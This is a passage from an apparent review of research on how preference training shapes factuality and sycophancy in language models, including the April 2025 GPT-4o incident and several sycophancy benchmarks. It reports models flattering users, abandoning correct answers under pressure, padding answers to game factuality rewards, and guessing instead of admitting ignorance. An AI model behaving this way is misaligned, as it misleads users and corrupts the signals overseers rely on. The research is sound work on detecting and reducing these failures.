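To find out what approval contributes, researchers have to measure accuracy before and after adding it. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *FLAME*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-70B on 3,200 human-written answers, then applied DPO to comparisons of helpfulness. The fine-tuned model itself judged which answers followed the instructions better, so the approval came from a model rather than from people.

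Lin and colleagues also built a second set of comparisons, for factuality. A language model separated prompts that call for facts, such as a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For each factual prompt, a checker split four answers into claims, compared the claims with retrieved documents, and paired the most accurate answer with the least accurate one. The researchers dropped a pair if the two answers differed in helpfulness by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

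The table shows the average number of claims per biography. The win rate comes from a separate test on general instructions, in which GPT-4 judged each model's responses against those of the model trained on helpfulness alone.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then helpfulness | 24.6 | 35.0 | – |
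| Fine-tuning, then factuality | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 51.7% |
| Revised fine-tuning, then both | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training for helpfulness added 8.2 false claims per biography and only 3.5 true ones. Much of the increase came from longer answers, since the share of true claims fell only from 44.7% to 42.3%. On a set of other factual prompts, that share rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, although the number of false claims still went up. Adding the factuality comparisons removed more than half of the extra false claims without making the model less helpful. Training on these comparisons alone removed all of the extra false claims but made the model considerably less helpful.

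The experiment in the last row also changes the fine-tuning stage. For factual prompts, Lin and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with answers from the pretrained model. The human answers may be more accurate, but they contain facts the model doesn't know, and imitating them can teach it to state details whether or not it knows them.

In a pilot study by Lin and colleagues, training Llama-2-7B to prefer more accurate biographies made its own less accurate. The pretrained model wrote biographies in which 55% of the claims were true when it had retrieved documents to draw on, compared with 39% without them. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on the more accurate biographies and used DPO to make it prefer them to the less accurate ones. The share of true claims fell from 36% to 24%. When they instead took the comparisons from the model's own biographies, selected by FactScore,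 the share rose to 42%. Accurate labels therefore help only if the model can produce the accurate answer from what it already knows.

Another drawback of labelling whole answers is that the preferred answer may still contain false sentences. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence separately and trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) uses true-or-false labels to correct comparisons in ordinary preference data where preference and factuality conflict.

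### True answers that don't help

Developers collect the comparisons for DPO before training starts. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a program scores them, so the model has more chances to find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, looked for a factuality reward that would survive this. They used VeriScore, which extracts the checkable claims from an answer and looks for evidence with Google Search. If F of an answer's T claims have support, the reward is

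F/(T + 1) + v · log(1 + F) + w · H.

The first term is close to the share of supported claims, the second rewards detail, and H is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model and 0 otherwise. The weights v and w set the importance of detail and helpfulness.

The first term favours short answers. An answer with nine claims, all true, scores 0.90, while one with 40 true claims out of 50 scores 0.78. The short answer still scores higher with v = 0.01, by 0.92 to 0.82, but with v = 0.1 the long one does, by 1.16 to 1.13, despite its ten errors. A developer who sets v therefore decides how many errors to accept in exchange for more information.

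Neither of the first two terms requires the claims to answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration lawyer, said it had no details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different weights and tested it on six sets of factual questions. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the original model.

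| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Share supported only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| With detail (v = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| With helpfulness (w = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| With both (v = w = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

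The model with the best factual scores had the lowest win rate because it filled its answers with true but largely irrelevant statements. Adding the helpfulness term to the basic reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points and lowered the share of supported claims by only 1.6 points. Training therefore still needs a judgement of overall quality, the signal that factuality rewards are supposed to correct, to keep the answers relevant. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly combines a checklist of facts with a preference reward model and a length penalty.

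DPO on comparisons scored with VeriScore reached nearly the same accuracy, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Chen and colleagues credit the better result to both online training and the reward. Their DPO comparisons included no check on helpfulness, so it is hard to say how much the online training contributed. Even in the best of these models, at least a quarter of the claims had no support.

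### Making it worthwhile to admit ignorance

A model can also avoid false claims by saying that it doesn't know. Whether this pays depends on the reward. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing then always pays, even at p = 1%. If a wrong answer scores −1 and abstaining scores 0, guessing earns

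p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only when p is above 50%. More generally, if abstaining scores a, the model should answer only when p is above (1 + a)/2.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two such rewards. Both gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For abstaining, the binary reward gave −1 and the three-valued reward gave 0. A separate language model graded the answers against a reference answer. The training algorithm samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With the three-valued reward, abstaining beats the average exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, so the model doesn't need to estimate p explicitly.

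The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved web pages to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Abstaining scores −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstaining scores 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-valued reward produced the most right answers, but it also produced as many wrong ones as RLHF and almost eliminated abstention. So a model can have every answer checked against the truth during training and still almost never admit ignorance. On a subset of questions that hardly any method answered correctly, the model trained with the two-valued reward was wrong nearly every time. The model trained with the three-valued reward answered 15.5% of them wrongly and abstained on the rest.

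The three-valued reward led to fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Without retrieved documents, it produced 31.0% right answers and 20.5% wrong ones, averaged over four datasets, compared with 36.7% and 63.3% for the two-valued reward.

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining. The second column below follows from the formula above.

| Score for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
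|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance. But they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as 0, so that reward matches the test. If an abstention were worth half a right answer to the user, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score higher, by about 52 points to 49. The best reward for abstaining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, and a wrong drug dose can do more harm than a wrong release date for a film.

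DPO was much less effective with the same information. Wei and colleagues trained the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer on questions it had failed in all 256 sampled attempts, and to prefer a right answer to a wrong one on the rest. With retrieved documents, the resulting model was wrong on 51.1% of questions on average, compared with 18.8% for online training with the three-valued reward. None of the DPO comparisons favored abstaining on questions that the model got right only occasionally, though abstaining would often have been the better choice.

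### Rewarding accurate confidence

Abstaining is all or nothing, but a user may want the model's best guess along with a warning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence, c, as a number between 0 and 1 with each answer. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

z − (c − z)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. With 50% confidence, the figures are 0.75 and −0.25. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

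p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

The last term is zero only when c = p, so the model gets the most reward by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, p², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model should also give its best answer.

Other reward combinations can favor deliberate errors. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is false and stating zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't fix this if the confidence score uses the logarithm of the probability instead of the squared error. An honest 50% guess would then earn 0.5 + log 0.5 on average, or about −0.19, while a deliberate error with zero confidence would earn 0.

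Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error, both in percentage points.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on those six |
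|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 53 | 53.3 | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 37 | 53.9 | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1 | 3 | 56.2 | 21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. Asking the model trained only on correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37 to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from the reward. The model trained with the calibration reward still had a large calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar datasets, and it sometimes stated high confidence in contradictory answers to the same question.

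Training on correctness alone made calibration on the other datasets worse than before training. No humans rated the answers, so raters' preference for confident writing can't explain this. The correction by Leng and colleagues rewards confidence in answers that raters or a reward model favour. The Brier reward instead scores confidence against the answer key, so it discourages confidence in a popular misconception as long as the key is right.

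### False statements that start before preference training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, instead trace hallucinations (plausible but false statements) to pretraining. They argue that a model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will inevitably produce some false ones. For example, if the training text hardly mentions a person's birthday, many dates look equally plausible, and a model that continues the text fluently will supply one.

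Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because most tests reward guessing. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each of 100 questions scores about 10 points if it always guesses, and makes about 90 false statements. If it always admits ignorance, it scores 0 and ranks lower. They therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, and think adding separate hallucination tests would not be enough.

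In the study by Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-70B already made 13.5 false claims per biography before any fine-tuning, alongside 15.3 true ones. Like the usual tests, the two-valued reward in *TruthRL* gives abstaining no advantage over a wrong answer, and the model trained with it stopped abstaining.

Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models from 2025, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. For QwQ-32B the figure was 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5. Chen and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code neglected factual accuracy. The models in each pair may differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the cause. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes scoring the factual accuracy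 of each reasoning step as well as the final answer.

A larger share of the claims in QwQ-32B's answers lacked support than in Qwen 2.5's. GPT-4o still preferred QwQ-32B's answers 68% of the time, so approval would not have revealed the problem.

Kalai and colleagues' account is about guessing, so it fits cases where the model lacks the answer. It fits less well where the model has the facts but misstates them, as the shopping assistant studied by Liang and colleagues did, or where it endorses a user's false belief that it could have corrected. Approval explains those errors better. The two explanations overlap, because human raters can reward guessing just as tests do. If a reward model learned to penalise refusals more than factual errors, as the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study did, guessing would get a higher reward than refusing at any level of confidence.

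### Errors in the checker

Rewarding truthful answers works only if the checker can recognize them. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model checker with simple rules, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got the rest wrong, plausibly because the rules rejected correct answers with unexpected wording. If a checker accepts only 60% of correct answers, a model that is right 80% of the time is marked right only 48% of the time, and abstaining earns more reward.

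An automated checker can also overstate progress. Tian and colleagues asked people to check answers from Llama-1-7B against the relevant Wikipedia article. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose by 26 points in the human check and 25 points when measured with FactScore. On medical questions, it rose by 18 points in the human check and 27 points with FactScore, so about a third of the FactScore gain did not appear in the human check. Chen and colleagues did not run a human check because of the cost. They used different checking models for training and the final test, but both checkers rely on VeriScore and may share its mistakes.

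*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) builds its comparisons from several imperfect checkers instead of one. The jury theorem applies to checkers as it does to raters, so combining checkers removes errors they make independently but not errors they share, such as those from a mistake in a source they all consult.

### Better-informed human raters

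Another way to correct the approval signal is to keep human raters and help them judge accuracy. Instructions alone may not do much. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues were told to look facts up, but they still marked far fewer factual errors than the researchers did.

Developers could realistically pay experts to label a fixed set of comparisons. Tian and colleagues cite professional fact-checkers who took about nine minutes and cost roughly $4 per biography. At that rate, checking all 2,960 biographies behind their own comparisons would take 444 hours and cost about $12,000. But experts could not keep up with online training, where the model needs scores for new answers at every step. Chen and colleagues had to cut VeriScore's checking time from two minutes per answer to under five seconds to make their experiment practical.

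A claim checker could also assist raters instead of replacing them, by listing the claims in each answer with the evidence for and against them. Raters would then judge relevance and usefulness, which the factuality scores don't measure, and would see errors they might miss in a quick reading. The same lists could help identify users' false beliefs, which a developer must know to apply the agreement penalty proposed by Shapira and colleagues. The training experiments described here used automatic scores, so they don't show how much a model would gain from assisted raters. A fair trial would give the same answers to raters with and without the evidence, train one model on each set of choices, and have specialists check both models' claims. Some of the evidence should be deliberately wrong, to show whether raters check the claims themselves or just follow the checker.

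## Observation of deployed assistants

Researchers ran the training experiments on models they could retrain and test at each stage. With ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, outsiders can only observe how the finished products behave, because the developers keep the details of their training private. In one case, though, a developer publicly explained how user feedback had probably made its assistant worse.

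### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered people, fed their anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

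OpenAI trains these models with several reward signals at once, based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and brought in more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

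A small shift in weights can greatly change how often a model agrees with users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a correction 0.5 points above an agreeing answer, while the user-feedback signal scores the agreeing answer 1 point higher. The correction leads by 0.35 points when the weights are 90% and 10%, but the agreeing answer leads by 0.1 when they are 60% and 40%. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β = 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 3% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

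OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The new version generally did well on the standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive data and released the update.

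The user trial was a poor safeguard because it mostly measured approval again, through thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and usage. The developer would need a test that measures something other than approval, such as the share of false beliefs that the model corrects.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned an optional early trial for users and more hands-on testing. These measures mostly make it more likely that OpenAI will catch a bad model before release. Focusing on long-term satisfaction would change the training target, but users can stay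 satisfied for a long time with a false answer they never check.

This is the best documented case of a developer linking a fault in a deployed assistant to its feedback signal, but the causal evidence is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change may have played a part. It withdrew the whole update, so the improvement afterwards doesn't show which change caused the fault. Training the same model with and without the thumbs signal would show that signal's effect, but neither account reports such a comparison. It is also unclear how far user ratings had shaped earlier models, because the first account describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of training, while the second presents the reward signal based on it as an addition.

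Neither account gives figures for factual accuracy. The fault OpenAI describes is mainly flattery and emotional validation, so the case provides little evidence of how many more false statements the update produced.

### Answers that change under challenge

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) measured sycophancy on questions with known answers. They gave ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions on mathematics and medicine, then challenged the answers. The challenges came in four strengths, each including the previous ones: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, an argument, and a fabricated citation. Another language model judged whether the answers before and after the challenge were correct.

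The models changed between right and wrong answers in 58.19% of cases, and Gemini had the highest rate. In 43.52% of cases, a wrong answer became right, which Fanous and colleagues call progressive sycophancy. In 14.66%, a right answer became wrong, which they call regressive sycophancy.

*FIGS* (2026), a later sycophancy test, criticises the practice of counting corrected mistakes as sycophancy along with abandoned correct answers. A model that corrects a mistake after a valid objection is doing what a user wants, but it adds to the overall rate as much as one that abandons a correct answer under pressure. For factual tasks, the 14.66% rate of abandoning correct answers is the better measure of harm.

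Even that figure understates how easily the models abandoned correct answers, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was already wrong. The models changed a wrong answer to a correct one in 43.52% of cases, so at most 56.48% of cases started with a correct answer. The models therefore abandoned at least 26% of their correct first answers.

Among challenges to a model's answer, plain contradictions produced the highest rate of changes towards the right answer, and fabricated citations produced the highest rate of changes towards the wrong one. A plain contradiction gives the model a reason to check its work but no new evidence. A model without access to the source can't easily tell that a citation is fake, so accepting it may reflect a failure to detect false evidence more than sycophancy. Models also adopted the user's view more often when it appeared in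 the original prompt than when it came after their first answer.

Fanous and colleagues found that once a model had given way to a user's pressure, it continued to do so in 78.5% of cases, whichever model they tested. Some changes may have had nothing to do with pressure, however, because a model's answers can vary when a user simply repeats the question. A neutral request to check the answer would provide a useful baseline.

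Because the test records only whether the answer is correct, it also misses failures such as heaping praise on a bad objection while keeping the right answer. The three assistants date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages don't show how current products behave.

### Affirmation in personal advice

People also ask assistants whether their own behavior in a quarrel was bad, a question with no answer key. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared people's replies to such questions with those of 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several open models. A version with more participants and slightly different figures appeared in *Science* in March 2026.

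According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did, on average. This figure seems to be the average of two gaps in percentage points, 47 and 51. In the 2025 version, people endorsed the user's actions in 39% of replies to general advice questions, and the models did so in about 86%, which is 47 points higher. The second set of questions came from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is at fault in a dispute. Cheng and colleagues used only posts in which readers had blamed the poster, so the human rate was zero by design. The models absolved the poster in 51% of cases.

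The choice of posts makes the second gap look larger than it would on a random sample of disputes, where people would sometimes side with the poster too. The first gap is based on a minority of the replies because Cheng and colleagues counted only explicit approval or disapproval, which left a median of 885 of the 3,027 advice questions per model. Other ways of counting gave the same pattern. In a third set, which described potentially harmful or deceitful acts, the models endorsed the user's action 47% of the time.

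Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on how people respond to affirmation. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The *Science* version involved more than 2,400 participants. The table shows how much the affirmed group's average ratings differed from the other group's in the 2025 version.

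| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the reply | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

People liked the affirming model better, even though it made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also didn't seem to notice the bias, since both groups described their model as objective at about the same rate. The models tested in the first part of the study rarely told users outright that they were right, and often expressed approval in neutral language. For example, one user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model replied that his actions seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

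Participants rated one reply or conversation without seeing the alternative, much as ChatGPT users do when they press the thumbs-up button. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward affirmation, and couldn't rely on the raters to correct for a bias they don't notice. The preference for affirmation was modest, about half a point on a seven-point scale, but strong optimisation could amplify it.

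The experiments do not show that people prefer affirmation to balanced advice, because the alternative model was instructed to treat the person's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, even when the conflict was ambiguous. Many people would dislike such a model for good reasons. A third group that talked to a model without either instruction would give a better estimate of what ordinary training rewards.

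The results also don't support Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people reward agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves. The gain in rated quality was 0.64 points for imagined disputes and 0.46 points for people's own disputes. The comparison is loose, since one group read a single reply and the other had a conversation.

For factual tasks, the evidence is indirect. Users can find out that a date or a drug dose is wrong by looking it up, which they can't do with a judgment such as whether they owe a friend an apology. They might therefore penalize false agreement more on factual questions, at least when they check.

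### Conversation history and memory

Most tests of sycophancy use a new conversation, but assistants often have a lot of information about their users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected real conversations from 38 US college students, who used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks. Each student sent an average of 90 queries, on subjects from coursework to cooking.

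The researchers then gave five models ten personal disputes, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short memory profile distilled from that history. The changes below are in percentage points.

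| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Without context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic of the five models, but a memory profile had a larger effect on it than on any of the others. A ranking based on fresh conversations can therefore mislead. After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI wrote that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

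The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user, which would explain why the full conversations usually had a smaller effect. Giving the models the profile without the instruction would test this. The researchers also created the profiles themselves, so the results may not match those from memory features in commercial products.

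Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Unrelated synthetic conversations of similar length raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's figures are less reliable than the others because long contexts often made it produce gibberish, which the researchers had to exclude.

A second test came closer to factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on subjects such as inflation and immigration, and the students rated how closely the explanation matched their own politics. Conversation history made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's views from the history, its explanations moved towards those views by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Two users could therefore get different accounts of the same subject even if neither states an opinion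 in the question. Every sentence in those accounts could be true, because a model can slant an explanation by choosing which policy to describe.

### Newer models

OpenAI reported that GPT-5, launched in August 2025, included changes to reduce sycophancy, but independent results are mixed. In the study by Jain and colleagues, GPT 5.1 was the only model that context did not make significantly more sycophantic, but it still found no fault with the user in 41% of its replies when given no context.

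*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested more recent assistants on personal and workplace conflicts, using language models to rate the replies on a six-item scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently had the lowest sycophancy scores. Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus had moderate to high scores. Personal conflicts tended to produce more sycophantic replies than workplace conflicts.

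The six items agreed closely with one another, which shows that the judges applied the scale consistently. Their ratings could still be wrong, because language models can share a mistaken idea of what excessive validation looks like. The differences between products suggest that assistants can be built without high sycophancy, but they don't show which developer's training method is responsible. The differences were also measured on interpersonal advice, and a model that readily tells users they were unkind might still abandon a correct date when challenged.

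### Why product tests cannot isolate RLHF

Measuring the effect of RLHF requires two models that differ only in whether they were trained with it, and public products aren't released in such pairs. Their developers also rarely disclose the data, the reward signals or the weight given to each signal. Even in its unusually detailed accounts of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI named the kinds of signal but didn't give their weights.

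Behaviour can also change while the trained model stays the same. OpenAI reduced the harm from its April update within hours by editing the system prompt, before it restored the old model. Jain and colleagues found that a memory profile and an instruction to personalise raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's sycophancy by 45 points. Someone who tests only the product sees the combined effect of training, instructions and memory, and could easily attribute all of it to training.

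Supervised fine-tuning causes similar confusion, since training on examples written in a warm tone can make a model less accurate even without preference training. Yang and colleagues tested three open models at each stage of training. Their tests included ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues that measures excessive validation in personal advice. The table shows the average rate of sycophancy at each stage.

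| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, so the final models' high rates are little evidence that RLHF rewards flattery. This weakens the suggestion by Cheng and colleagues that optimising for user satisfaction has probably already pushed deployed models towards appeasement. It doesn't refute the suggestion, because these three small models, unlike GPT-4o, did not learn from the ratings of millions of users. The first column, which covers the base models, is the least certain, because those models needed a different prompt format and Yang and colleagues could score only their coherent replies.

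Later training stages can also matter. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards after preference training. During this last stage, OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions on one test rose from 81.8% to 93.5%, while preference training had raised it by only 2.2 points. The last stage rewards correct answers rather than agreement with users' politics, so the rise was presumably a side effect.

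Developers can run comparisons that outsiders can't. They could train two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one with user ratings and one without, and give both the same system prompt and no memory. They could then test the copies on questions with known answers, both with and without a user who suggests a wrong answer. This would show how much the ratings affect accuracy and agreement with the user. OpenAI wrote that it had tested many of the changes in its April update individually before combining them, so it already has most of what it needs for such a test.
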